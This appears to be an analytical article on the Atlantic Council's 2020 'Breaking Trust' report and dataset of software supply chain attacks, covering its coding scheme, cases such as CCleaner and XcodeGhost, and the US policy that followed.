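# The Atlantic Council's Breaking Trust report and dataset on software supply chain attacks

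## How the report came about and how its dataset was built

*Breaking Trust* is a report by Trey Herr, June Lee, William Loomis and Stewart Scott on attacks that reach victims through software they already trust. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published it in July 2020 with a public dataset of 115 incidents from the preceding decade. The four authors wrote it for the Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, which works on issues that involve both geopolitics and computer security.

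A software supply chain is the code, tools, people and delivery channels through which developers write, build, distribute and update software. It is long partly because vendors keep revising a program for years, whereas a physical machine changes little after it leaves the factory, and every update is a new delivery into the customer's systems. It is also long because developers build on code that other people wrote. In 2020 Treck, a US company whose software lets small devices communicate over the internet, learned of nineteen critical vulnerabilities in its products. The flaws also affected devices from nearly a dozen other manufacturers, including Intel and Caterpillar. An attacker who alters code that many products share can reach many organisations without breaking into any of them directly.

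The Atlantic Council launched the project in autumn 2019, and Herr (2021), in slides for a security conference, dates the collection of incidents from October of that year. Washington was then debating supply chain security, but mostly in relation to 5G mobile networks and the manufacture of their hardware. Herr and colleagues thought this debate neglected software, which they considered more important. Software inside network equipment determines what path data takes and whether it stays confidential, and the telecommunications industry was moving still more functions from hardware into software. Western armed forces had also spent a generation buying commercial software for logistics, sensors and weapons. The claim that policymakers had neglected software rests on Herr and colleagues' reading of the debate, since their dataset records incidents and contains nothing about policy attention.

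### Attacks and disclosures

Breaking Trust defines an attack as an incident in which someone gains access to software somewhere in its supply chain and inserts malicious code to compromise a target that relies on that software. A disclosure is a publicly reported vulnerability that someone could exploit to carry out such an attack. Because almost any serious flaw could play some part in an attack, the dataset includes only those that would let an attacker inject malicious code. It excludes flaws that would only make the code more harmful once it had arrived.

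The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust* codes an entry as an attack when a vulnerability was disclosed alongside an ongoing attack. An attack can also be included without a vulnerability report, as long as it was made public. According to the codebook, some incidents are "a little of both", and attackers may have exploited some of the disclosed flaws without anyone noticing. "Disclosure" therefore means only that the authors knew of no exploitation when they coded the entry.

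The dataset is somewhat broader than the report's one-sentence definition of a software supply chain attack. One category covers apps that attackers wrote themselves and disguised as legitimate, such as a phone wallpaper app containing malware. Uploading a fake app to a store abuses a delivery channel but doesn't alter anyone else's software, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude many of these cases. Including them is defensible because app stores are part of how software reaches people.

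### Collection and coding

*Breaking Trust* draws its dataset from a manual web search for news articles, industry reports and researchers' write-ups. The search did not cover patch notes, the lists of fixes that vendors issue with updates, which the report names as future work. It produced 115 entries for 2010 to 2020. *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023), the page for later and larger versions of the dataset, divides these into 82 attacks and 33 disclosures. Each entry has a name, a date, a short technical summary, links to the reporting, the affected code and its owner, and the downstream target.

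Most of the analysis relies on five fields. Codebase is the kind of software involved: the machine's own operating system and applications ("first-party"), third-party applications, first- or third-party firmware (the low-level code that runs a device's hardware), open-source software, or an app the attackers made. Attack vector is how the attacker edited the code undetected. Several of its categories concern code signing, a cryptographic check that code comes from its stated author and has not changed since it was signed. An attacker may steal or buy a signing certificate, exploit a badly built signature check, or insert malicious code before the developer signs. Other categories cover default passwords, access to an account with editing rights, and code that needed no trusted signature.

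Distribution vector is the route by which the altered code reached victims. Its eleven named options range from hijacked updates and app stores to infected USB sticks. Impact is what the malicious code did or could have done, such as extracting data, opening a backdoor, diverting payments or damaging physical equipment. Supply chain potential applies only to disclosures and records what the flaw would have offered an attacker, such as the login of someone who can edit the code.

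Two further fields are ordinal scales, whose numbers rank entries without measuring the distance between them, so an average of the scores would mean little. Infectious potential describes how close the malware must get to its target to spread, from 0 (physical access) through 1 (product components), 2 (store download) and 3 (network connection) to 4 (a worm, which spreads by itself). Depth of impact runs from 1 (application) through 2 (update), 3 (operating system) and 4 (firmware) to 5 (physical system). The depth scale is odd in including updates, which are a way into a machine rather than a layer of it like applications, operating systems and firmware.

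### The CCleaner compromise, coded

CCleaner is a popular clean-up tool for personal computers made by Piriform, which the antivirus firm Avast bought in 2017. On 13 September 2017, Cisco Talos (2017), the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found that CCleaner's official download server was supplying an installer that contained malware. The infected version, 5.33, had come out on 15 August with Piriform's valid digital signature, and a clean version had replaced it on 12 September.

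Once a user ran the program, the malware decrypted itself in memory and waited 601 seconds, probably to outlast automated analysis. It shut down if the user lacked administrator rights. Otherwise it collected details of the machine, sent them to the attackers' server, and could then fetch and run more code. The Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust* (2021), a follow-up report on a later espionage campaign, says about 2.27 million users received the tainted version. The attackers were interested in very few of them. Cisco Talos examined files taken from the attackers' server and found a list of organisations, including Cisco, chosen to receive a second payload. It also confirmed at least 20 victim machines in records that covered only four days.

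The table applies the codebook to these published accounts. It is a reconstruction, and the dataset's own entry may differ.

| Field | Coding | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2017, by 15 August at the latest | Release of version 5.33; the intruders had entered Piriform's network earlier |
| Attack or disclosure | Attack | Intruders altered the software and users installed it |
| Affected code and owner | CCleaner 5.33; Piriform, by then part of Avast | The malware sat in the 32-bit program |
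| Downstream target | Technology and telecommunications companies | Selective delivery of the second payload |
| Codebase | Third-party application | Piriform did not make the machines or their operating system |
| Attack vector | Account access and pre-signature insertion | Stolen credentials; valid signature on malicious code |
| Distribution vector | Hijacked updates | Delivery over the vendor's own channel |
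| Supply chain potential | Not applicable | The field covers disclosures only |
| Impact | Data extraction; remote command execution or download | System details sent out; further code fetched |
| Attacker | State; possibly the Chinese group APT17 | Attribution by Kaspersky and others |
| Infectious potential | 3 (network connection) | Spread over the internet, with no worm |
| Depth of impact | 2 (update) or 3 (operating system) | Arrived as an update; ran with administrator rights |

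The web edition of the Atlantic Council's *Breaking trust* dates Cisco Talos's disclosure of the CCleaner attack to September 2018, a year late. Talos's own post describes the discovery in September 2017, and Fortune's *CCleaner Hack Affects Millions* (2017) appeared on 18 September that year. A companion page, the Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, has the right year but gives September as the month in which the attackers got into a developer account, when the tainted version had already been out for weeks. The codebook dates each entry by the best estimate of when the attack began, so CCleaner belongs in 2017. Moving one entry by a year makes a visible difference in the yearly chart, where the tallest bar represents no more than thirty incidents.

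The attack vector is the hardest field to settle. The web edition states that the attackers used a developer's account to obtain a valid certificate, but later that they stole Piriform's certificates. A diagram in the 2021 follow-up labels the case only as account access, while the text describes intruders who used stolen credentials to enter through a developer's workstation and then reached the systems on which Piriform built its software. Cisco Talos had inferred something similar from the valid signature and a trace of the build process left in the file, although its researchers could not rule out an insider. If the malware was added during the build, Piriform's normal process would have signed it, and the attackers would not have needed to steal a certificate. The label matters because the remedies differ, and locking up signing keys does not stop code that is already malicious when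 the developer signs it. The label also affects the totals in the 2021 breakdown of hijacked updates, which lists 17 cases of stolen certificates and 2 of pre-signature insertion.

Even classifying an attack as a hijacked update takes some judgement. Cisco Talos noted that the free version of CCleaner had no automatic updates, so many victims may have downloaded the tainted installer by hand. The codebook's category for direct downloads is only for rare cases outside an update server. Herr and colleagues list CCleaner as a hijacked update, and their definition is broad enough to include it because it covers any established update system.

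### Why the categories add up to more than 115

An entry can carry several labels in the same field. The report's chart of codebases has 15 labels for first-party operating systems and applications, 11 for first-party firmware, 47 for third-party applications, 15 for third-party firmware, 25 for open-source software, 24 for attacker-made apps and 4 for unknown. The total is 141, which is 26 more than the number of entries. Labels can overlap because one kind of software can contain another. In 2019, for example, McAfee researchers found a flaw in the firmware of Avaya desk phones that came from unmaintained open-source code, so someone coding the entry could reasonably label it as both firmware and open-source software.

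Percentages therefore depend on whether one divides by entries or labels. Third-party applications feature in 47 of 115 entries, or 41 percent, but make up 47 of 141 labels, or 33 percent. The first figure is the more natural one to use because it measures how often an incident involved this kind of software. However, shares of entries total 123 percent because some entries have more than one label, so adding two shares together can count an incident twice.

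Counting attacks and disclosures together also makes the report's percentages harder to interpret. Herr and colleagues write that states account for "almost a quarter" of the dataset, which is 27 attacks out of 115 entries. But a disclosure has no attacker, so the share should be taken from the 82 attacks alone. That makes it 33 percent, and "almost a quarter" understates one of the report's main findings. In *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) reproduced a summary of the report in which 27 percent of "these attacks" targeted software updates. That could mean 31 of 115 entries or 22 of 82 attacks, since both round to 27 percent. In the 2021 follow-up, the base is clear: 36 update cases out of 138 attacks and disclosures, or 26 percent. Those 36 cases would be about 35 percent of the 103 attacks in Herr's slides from the same year.

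### What a count of public incidents can support

Breaking Trust describes its sample as "consistent but not random". It claims no statistical significance and draws no conclusions about how frequent attacks are in the wider population. The report treats the dataset as a lower bound because it leaves out incidents that never became public, and says it is likely to undercount attacks on certain high-value targets. Coverage of the Global South is thin because the security industry looks there less. For the same reason, the report's survey of state attacks leans towards China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which researchers habitually watch.

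The dataset gives a minimum number of attacks, but the true proportion of each kind could be higher or lower than recorded. State attacks would make up a larger share than recorded if espionage stays hidden more often than crude app-store malware, and a smaller share if analysts publish eagerly on foreign spies and ignore petty theft. The dataset doesn't show which effect is larger.

The same problem affects trends over time. The number of attacks entered for a given year is roughly the number that took place, multiplied by the share that somebody detected, the share of those that became public, and the share of those that the searches for Breaking Trust found. Suppose attackers carry out 40 attacks every year. If the dataset includes 10 percent of them at the start of the decade and 30 percent at the end, the yearly count rises from 4 to 12 with no increase in attacks. A rising share is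 plausible, given that destructive cases such as NotPetya in 2017 drew policymakers' attention to supply chain attacks. Delayed detection instead lowers the most recent counts, because attacks from 2019 or 2020 that nobody had found by July 2020 are missing from the counts for those years.

The dataset's dates are also imprecise, because the codebook substitutes the date of discovery where no start date is identifiable. Breaking Trust refers to the "2017 Kingslayer attack", an attack on a tool for Windows administrators. Researchers at the security firm RSA disclosed it in February 2017, but the Council's 2021 follow-up implies that the campaign began around 2016.

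*Breaking Trust* nevertheless concludes that attacks became "only more common and effective" over the decade. The claim that they became more common contradicts the report's own footnote. The dataset can show that recorded incidents increased, but showing that attacks themselves increased would require a source with constant coverage, such as one app store's removals under unchanged screening.

The word "effective" is even harder to defend, because a success rate requires a count of failures, and failed attacks seldom make the news. Severity does not obviously rise through the decade either. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and would score 5 for depth of impact, dates from the decade's first years, and Breaking Trust places three attacks from 2011 and 2012 among the most destructive in the dataset. The report's claim that attackers consistently struck the same sensitive parts of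 the supply chain is better supported, because even an undercount can show that such attacks keep happening.

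## How attackers compromised signing, updates, open-source code and app stores

The Atlantic Council's report groups its findings into five trends: attacks by states, abuse of code signing, hijacked updates, attacks on open-source software, and attacks through app stores. The trends overlap because one is defined by the attacker (a state), another by the safeguard abused (code signing), and others by the route to the victim (an update or an app store). NotPetya, for example, one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, was carried out by a state and reached its first victims through a hijacked update.

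### Code signing and its failures

To sign a program, the developer runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short string called a hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. The developer then encrypts the hash with a secret number called a private key and sends the encrypted hash with the program as its signature. The recipient's computer decrypts the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have, and compares the resulting hash with its own hash of the program. If the two match, the file is the one the developer signed. An organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the key holder's identity by issuing a certificate, which links the public key to a name and has an expiry date.

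A valid signature doesn't show that code is harmless. If an intruder alters a program before the developer signs it, the developer ends up signing the malware too. The Atlantic Council's follow-up report describes how the software firm SolarWinds unknowingly signed and shipped such an update in the Sunburst espionage campaign, and Piriform probably did the same with CCleaner. In an intrusion that Adobe made public in 2012, the attackers instead broke into one of its build servers, which turn source code into finished programs, and from there they could use Adobe's signing system to sign their own malicious files.

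An attacker who obtains a private key can sign anything without further access to the developer's systems. In the ShadowHammer attack of 2018, intruders used two legitimate certificates belonging to the computer maker ASUS to send malicious updates to nearly a million machines. The malware searched for about 600 specific computers by their network hardware addresses and downloaded a second payload only to those. Other attackers buy certificates from people who got them by bribing an employee, finding a careless reseller or deceiving a certificate authority. The most trusted kind sells for $1,600 to $1,800, according to the report. Authorities can revoke a compromised certificate, but often nobody notices the theft until malware signed with the certificate appears.

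The report's clearest case of an attack on the cryptography itself is Flame, a spying toolkit that researchers discovered in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. A signature covers only a file's hash, so if two files have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. Cryptographers had known for years how to produce such pairs, called collisions, for MD5, an old hash function. Flame's makers used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate and pass their malware off as a Microsoft update. According to the Atlantic Council's page on state attacks, Flame infected about 1,000 systems, far fewer than ShadowHammer.

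In many other cases, attackers did not have to forge a signature. Some firmware, for example, does not use code signing. The Atlantic Council's *Breaking Trust Database Codebook* (2020) classifies cases as "self-signed/unsigned" if attackers signed the software themselves or needed no signature.

The report includes a grid that counts how often each attack vector occurs with each distribution vector. The table below shows the total for each row, and the column totals follow. Both sets of totals are sums of the printed cells and do not appear in the report.

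| Distribution vector | Pairings | Most frequent attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain service provider | 55 | Unknown or other (23); broken signature system (10); default password (7); account access (7) |
| Hijacked updates | 35 | Stolen or bought certificate (13); account access (9); unknown or other (7) |
| Proprietary app store | 25 | Self-signed or unsigned (17) |
| Open-source dependency | 22 | Self-signed or unsigned (9); account access (6); unknown or other (6) |
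| Third-party app store | 10 | Self-signed or unsigned (6) |
| Development software | 10 | Pre-signature insertion (5) |
| Typosquatting (lookalike names) | 9 | Self-signed or unsigned (8) |
| All other routes | 23 | Unknown or other (9); account access (6) |

One attack can produce more than one pairing. If attackers used a developer's account to plant malware that spread first through an update and then as a worm, the attack fills two cells. This is why the 115 entries produce 189 pairings.

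Self-signed or unsigned software makes up 49 of the 140 pairings with an identified attack vector (35 percent), more than any other vector. Account access makes up 31, stolen or bought certificates 24, and broken signature systems 17. The report calls overcoming code signing "a critical step in any supply chain attack", which is too strong, because attackers who used self-signed or unsigned software did not need anyone else's signature. Stronger signing would do little against, for example, a malicious wallpaper app signed by its own author.

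### Hijacked updates

In January 2014, suspicious activity was discovered in the control room of Monju, an experimental nuclear reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. A computer there had installed a routine update for GOM Player, a free media player popular in parts of Asia, and attackers had put malware in the update. The malware gave them access to more than 40,000 internal emails. According to Breaking Trust, Monju was an unlikely target for an attack on such a popular program, so the computer was probably infected only because someone at the plant used the player.

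NotPetya did far more damage. In 2017 Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, compromised an update for MEDoc, a Ukrainian tax program. The malware then copied itself from machine to machine, using exploits stolen from US intelligence, and wiped the computers it infected. It spread well beyond Ukraine, disrupted companies such as Maersk, FedEx and Merck, and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Much of the harm came from the malware's ability to spread without further updates, so NotPetya is poor evidence of how much harm a hijacked update does by itself.

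The report opens with a less clear-cut example, a campaign called Dragonfly 2.0. From 2015 to 2017, attackers entered the networks of more than twenty energy firms in the United States and Europe. Some victims had accepted what looked like an update to Adobe's Flash Player. The Atlantic Council describes this as impersonating a trusted vendor's updates and mentions no intrusion into Adobe's update system. If attackers did not breach that system, the method was closer to phishing than to NotPetya, and Adobe could not have prevented it by securing its servers.

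Attackers who hijacked updates most often used stolen or bought certificates (13 pairings in the dataset) or account access (9). These make up 22 of the 28 pairings of a hijacked update with a known attack vector, and only 2 involve a broken signature system. Breaking Trust infers that ordinary network security matters more here than new cryptography. Companies already restrict access to sensitive systems, but they need to do so more rigorously for the servers on which they build, sign and distribute software.

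The counts support that inference, but the certificate category combines theft with purchase, and a software company cannot stop an attacker from buying a certificate issued to somebody else. If many of the 13 were purchases, part of the remedy lies with certificate authorities and their resellers. Cases such as CCleaner, ShadowHammer and the Adobe intrusion suggest that most of the best-known attacks involved theft or break-ins, but the grid does not separate theft from purchase.

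### Open-source packages

Programmers usually get open-source code as ready-made packages from public repositories, and one package often depends on many others. The report describes how a programmer accidentally broke other people's software by withdrawing 273 packages from npm, a repository for JavaScript. One of them, left-pad, only added zeros to the left of a piece of text. So many programs relied on it, directly or through other packages, that there were hundreds of failures a minute until npm restored it two hours later. An attacker who had altered left-pad could have reached the same programs.

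Attackers used two main methods against open-source software. One was to take over an account with the right to edit an existing package. In one such attack, which the report dates to March 2019, someone inserted a backdoor into strong_password, a Ruby package (or "gem") that websites use to judge the strength of passwords. Users downloaded the gem more than 500 times before a developer auditing the code noticed the change.

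The other method, known as typosquatting, was to publish a malicious package under a name easily mistaken for that of a popular one. In February 2020, two accounts uploaded more than 700 such packages to the Ruby repository, with malware that redirected Bitcoin payments to the attackers' wallets. The packages drew more than 100,000 downloads in total, or roughly 140 each, compared with more than 500 for the single hijacked gem. But lookalikes required no break-in and were easy to produce in bulk. Download counts are only a rough guide to the number of victims, since automated systems also copy packages.

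Signing is also a limited defence against typosquatting. A signature could confirm who uploaded a lookalike package, but the victim has still chosen the wrong one. Checking new package names and uploads would address that problem more directly. Protecting maintainers' logins is more useful against account takeovers.

According to the report, criminals were behind most of the open-source attacks, and discovery was generally quick. Its own examples give some reason to doubt the claim about discovery. Malicious code in Python's package repository went unnoticed for months in 2017, and the compromise of strong_password was found because one person happened to read the code. The dataset also covers only public incidents, so it leaves out attacks that are still undiscovered and will tend to make detection look faster than it is.

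### App stores and developer tools

The report describes three ways of getting malware into an app store. The simplest is to write an app that looks legitimate. In 2017, malware called ExpensiveWall was hidden in more than 50 apps on Google's Play Store. It used encryption to get past Google's screening, then sent premium-rate text messages and charged users for services they had not ordered. Users downloaded the apps between 1 million and 4.2 million times. Google removed the apps from the store, but this did not remove them from phones where they were already installed.

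Attackers can also add malware to someone else's app and offer the altered copy, usually through an unofficial store. In 2016, the makers of Pokémon Go released the game in some countries before others. Attackers put a version containing the DroidJack spying tool on third-party stores, where players who didn't want to wait found it. The app asked for more permissions than the real game, and users who granted them gave it access to almost all the data on their phones.

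The third way is to tamper with the tools that developers use. XcodeGhost was an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone and Mac apps. Attackers posted it on Chinese file-sharing services in 2015, and many developers in China used it because Apple's official version was slow to download there. Their apps, including the Chinese messaging app WeChat, then contained malware without their knowledge, and Apple accepted them into its store. Signing the apps didn't protect against this, because the tool had inserted the malware before the developers signed them. Five of the ten pairings for development software in the grid have this attack vector.

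The report wrongly says XcodeGhost affected "more than 500 users", probably because the word "million" dropped out. The Atlantic Council's companion page, *App stores in focus* (2020), gives "over 500 million users". *Malware XcodeGhost Infects 39 iOS Apps, Including WeChat*, published by the security firm Palo Alto Networks soon after the discovery, similarly estimated that the malware affected hundreds of millions of people.

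A 2021 lawsuit between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, produced better evidence. VICE's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes internal Apple emails that put the number of customers who had downloaded affected apps at 128 million, including 18 million in the United States. Those customers downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps a total of 203 million times. SecurityWeek reported the same totals. The best available figure is 128 million, because Apple could count downloads from its own store and outside researchers could not. It is about a quarter of the companion page's estimate and more than 250,000 times the number in the report.

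People with an infected app on their phone did not necessarily lose anything. Apple wrote in 2015 that it had no information that anyone had used the malware maliciously. It also denied that the code could request customers' iCloud passwords, whereas the Atlantic Council describes fake alerts for phishing and the theft of passwords from the clipboard. Apple had an interest in playing down the danger, but neither account shows that many people lost data.

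XcodeGhost is one of only four successful attacks on Apple's store in the dataset, compared with more than a dozen on Google's store and third-party stores. Counting incidents gives it the same weight as a malicious wallpaper campaign. SimBad, another attack through developer tools, had a similarly wide reach. Trey Herr's 2021 slides for the Atlantic Council trace it to an advertising kit that developers built into 206 Android apps with about 150 million downloads. But some such attacks had no effect on phones. In 2018, at least 145 apps on Google's store contained malware designed to record keystrokes on Windows computers.

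The summary that Schneier reproduced attributes 22 percent of "these attacks" to app stores. As with its 27 percent for updates, it is unclear whether this is a share of all 115 entries or of the 82 attacks counted by Loomis and colleagues, since 22 percent fits both 25 of 115 and 18 of 82. All entries is more likely, because Herr's slides on the enlarged dataset give 26 percent for updates and 25 percent for app stores as shares of "incidents". Later Atlantic Council slides, dated October 2021, again use the word "attacks", so the wording is not conclusive. Both sets of slides also combine app stores with developer tools, so the rise from 22 to 25 percent may reflect the wider category.

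### Attacks by states

Of the 27 state attacks, the report attributes eleven to China, five to Russia, three to the United States, and one each to North Korea, Iran, India, Egypt and Vietnam. It attributes the other three (Flame, the Adobe intrusion and the Duqu spyware) to unnamed states because the attacks were so sophisticated and targeted. Without these three, states account for 29 percent of the 82 attacks instead of 33 percent.

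The evidence of Iranian involvement is weaker still. In 2020 a campaign using malware called Kwampirs reached energy companies through their software suppliers, after the attackers exploited default passwords. The link to Iran rests on similarities between Kwampirs and Shamoon, a data-wiping program used by a group with Iranian connections. Breaking Trust says that nobody had directly attributed the campaign to Iran.

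The report also mentions the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax among the state incidents. The intruders exploited a known flaw in open-source software that Equifax had not updated. Nobody had inserted malicious code into that software, so the breach does not meet the report's definition of a supply chain attack.

States were more likely than other attackers to hijack updates, according to the report, but China accounts for much of this. Eight of the eleven Chinese attacks hijacked updates. Most began with a third-party application, and all of them extracted data or could have. The North Korean attack also used updates. In 2013 the attackers compromised two file-sharing services and used their customers' computers to flood South Korean government websites with traffic. The Indian, Egyptian and Vietnamese cases all involved malicious apps in an official app store. Two of the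 three US cases went through service providers, and in one of them the attackers rewrote the firmware of hard drives.

Russian attackers used several distribution vectors in all five of their attacks, and three of the attacks had targets in the energy sector. Five cases are too few to establish a national style, especially when analysts may attribute an attack to Russia partly because it resembles earlier Russian ones. The dataset includes Stuxnet, which became public in 2010 and which the report attributes to the United States and Israel. This conflicts with the report's suggestion, based on a first recorded Chinese case from 2011, that China began attacking supply chains before other states.

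### Service providers, the missing trend

Supply chain service providers have 55 pairings in the grid, more than any other distribution vector and 20 more than hijacked updates. Yet none of the report's five trends is about them. The report gives them a few sentences in its discussion of updates, though its executive summary mentions a 2018 attack that breached eleven Saudi companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

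One reason may be that the category covers dissimilar cases. The Atlantic Council's codebook defines it as software used by a supplier that then passes the malicious code on to customers, and its examples range from climate-control services to firmware makers and server maintenance firms. The definition excludes vendors that fit an earlier category, so it is partly a catch-all. The attack vector is unknown, other or not applicable in 23 of the 55 pairings. The grid also includes both attacks and disclosures, so some of these pairings may describe flaws that researchers found in suppliers' products but no attacker is known to have used.

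Even so, the pairings with a known vector look quite different from those for updates. Of the 32, ten involve broken signature systems and seven involve default passwords, which appear nowhere else in the grid. More than half of the identified weaknesses were therefore in the design of the supplier's product. The report's main lesson from hijacked updates is that suppliers need tighter network security, but that would not fix a password shared by every device or a signature check that accepts forgeries.

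## What the report asked of US policymakers and what followed

The Atlantic Council's 2020 report makes 17 recommendations, most of them to US agencies and Congress. Many involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Several concern the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. The table groups the recommendations by the report's three clusters and three time horizons.

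| Cluster | First | Next | Over the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the baseline | 1. NIST "Life Cycle Security Overlay"; 2. free cloud implementations of it, with SBOMs; 3. release of security tools | 4. Match the Overlay to international and EU standards; 5. make software part of 5G diplomacy | 6. Maturity model tied to federal contracts |
| Protect open source | 7. CISA grants; 8. CISA support office | 9. Nonprofit to maintain tools; 10. transatlantic funding initiative | 11. Liability for repositories and app stores |
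| Counter systemic threats | 12. Intelligence study of links between states and criminals; 13. joint investigation and attribution with allies; 14. support for strong cryptography | 15. Annual industry survey of attacks; 16. promotion of SBOMs abroad | 17. More disclosure of flaws in code signing and similar safeguards |

Recommendations 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 11 all assume that NIST has produced the Overlay.

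### The Overlay

Herr and colleagues wanted NIST and industry to assemble an overlay for the software supply chain, which is a selection of security controls adapted to that purpose. Controls are safeguards such as restricting who can log in to a server, and NIST catalogues them in its publication SP 800-53. The overlay would combine existing controls, a new family of supply chain controls in the catalogue's fifth revision, and good practice from publications such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. Agencies responsible for particular industries would work with companies to put the overlay into use, and NIST would consider their requests for changes in an 18-month revision cycle.

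Cloud providers would then make the Overlay easier to apply. *Breaking Trust* called on Amazon, SAP, Microsoft, Google, Dell and IBM to publish free reference implementations, which are working examples that customers can copy instead of designing a secure process from scratch. It also called for companies, open-source projects and the Defense Department to release tools to automate the work. The National Security Agency (NSA) had set a precedent by releasing Ghidra, its tool for analysing finished programs.

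The last step would be to press suppliers to comply. The NSA and an industry group would write a maturity model, a scale for grading how well a supplier applies the Overlay. The Defense Department would require a minimum level from its prime contractors, and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, would use the model to evaluate new IT contracts. Breaking Trust expressed hope that private buyers would follow.

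The plan suits hijacked updates, where the usual failure was poor protection of networks and build servers. A three-person company is also more likely to copy a free example than to work through a catalogue of controls. But until the contract rules took effect, a supplier that ignored the Overlay would lose nothing, and cloud companies would have no duty to publish anything. *Breaking Trust* admitted that SP 800-53 often puts compliance ahead of managing risk, but still preferred it to a new specification that might take many years.

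### Federal rules for software suppliers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, ordering NIST and other agencies to strengthen software supply chain security. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework became the basis of the rules for suppliers, rather than a new Overlay. The framework cannot be a result of the Atlantic Council's report, because the report listed it as an existing source for the Overlay.

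The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then used federal purchasing to enforce secure development, as the report had proposed, but by a simpler method. Its memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain third-party software. A supplier either attested or did not, whereas the maturity model would have assigned a grade. CISA developed a standard form for the attestations, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and smaller attacks on federal suppliers, which is a more direct explanation than the Atlantic Council's influence.

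Herr testified to two House science subcommittees on 25 May 2021 about improving supply chain security after SolarWinds, according to the Atlantic Council's project page. Biden had signed the order 13 days earlier, so the testimony cannot have shaped it. Officials could have read the report, which had been public for ten months. On the project page, the Council links to Herr's commentary on the order but claims no credit for the order itself.

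Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed in January 2025, would have required suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. President Trump's Executive Order 14306 removed those provisions that June but kept instructions for NIST to update its framework.

On 23 January 2026, OMB dropped the attestation requirement. Its memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calls the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set policies to match their own risks. They may still use the attestation form, and the memo continues to refer them to NIST's framework.

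Herr and colleagues had a reservation about SP 800-53 similar to OMB's complaint about compliance, but they wanted the opposite remedy, a shared standard that would make security cheaper for small firms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the new policy as a shift away from a standardised, government-wide approach. A supplier with ten federal customers could now face ten different sets of requirements.

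### Lists of components

SBOMs are most useful after somebody discovers a flaw in a common component, because an organisation can search its SBOMs instead of questioning every vendor. *Avoiding the Success Trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023), a later Atlantic Council report, urged government to collect them from suppliers. New York-Presbyterian Hospital already used SBOMs regularly by then. They are less useful against an attack like the one on CCleaner, because a list that correctly named CCleaner 5.33 would not have revealed that it contained malware.

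The 2020 report proposed building on a draft from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and promoting SBOMs to allies. NTIA published its minimum elements, the information that every SBOM should contain, in July 2021. On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations replaced them with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which adds ten elements, including a signature from the SBOM's author and a hash of each component. The hash can expose a file that someone swapped after the vendor made the SBOM.

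The partners include agencies from all but one of the six countries that the 2020 report named as priorities for SBOM diplomacy, the exception being Britain. Among them are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which the report proposed starting with. The partners closely match the report's list, but NTIA's work was under way before the report, and CISA presents the new document as an update of NTIA's.

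The new elements do not require anyone to supply an SBOM. OMB's January memo lets agencies choose whether to put an SBOM clause in their contracts, although Application Security Standards' *SBOM Executive Order*, published in December 2026, still describes Executive Order 14028 as asking agencies to require SBOMs in applicable purchases. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as CISA notes, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

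### Money and staff for open-source software

Herr and colleagues called it a "striking lapse" that the United States did not fund the security of open-source software as it did other infrastructure. They asked Congress to give CISA at least $25 million a year for grants, through open applications and spot grants of up to $500,000. A new CISA office of six to eight people would help administer the money and work with open-source developers, companies and allies. It would first map which packages depend on which others, to find obscure but important ones like left-pad.

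The Defense Department would also create a nonprofit to maintain the tools released for the Overlay. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute would support it under a defence contract worth at least $10 million a year, and the Linux Foundation would choose which tools and projects to prioritise. A Transatlantic Infrastructure Initiative, modelled on the CISA grants, would bring in European allies.

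CISA took up open-source security, mainly by giving advice. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), an Atlantic Council study of open-source funding, records that CISA published a roadmap in September 2023 and that the government set up an interagency initiative on the subject. In July 2026 CISA issued a guide for federal agencies that covers topics including patching, risk assessment and responsible participation in open-source projects (Jamison, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*, 2026). The guide may improve how agencies use open-source code, but it does not fund maintenance of that code.

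The grants had not appeared by February 2023, when Scott and colleagues wrote that open-source code still lacked "consistent government backing". DFRLab lists a National Science Foundation programme and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund among the funders, but neither is the CISA programme the report proposed.

Congress showed more interest after Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source logging package, became public in December 2021. Herr testified about it to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 8 February 2022, and senators introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act the same year. Scott and colleagues cite the bill as a sign that Congress saw CISA as the logical agency to track federal use of open-source code. But the bill shows only what its sponsors thought, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

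Herr's two appearances are evidence that committees sought the Atlantic Council's advice after major incidents, but not that they adopted its proposals. The incidents also called for different remedies. The Overlay addresses tampering like that at SolarWinds, but Log4Shell was an accidental flaw, so paying maintainers and mapping dependencies were more relevant to it.

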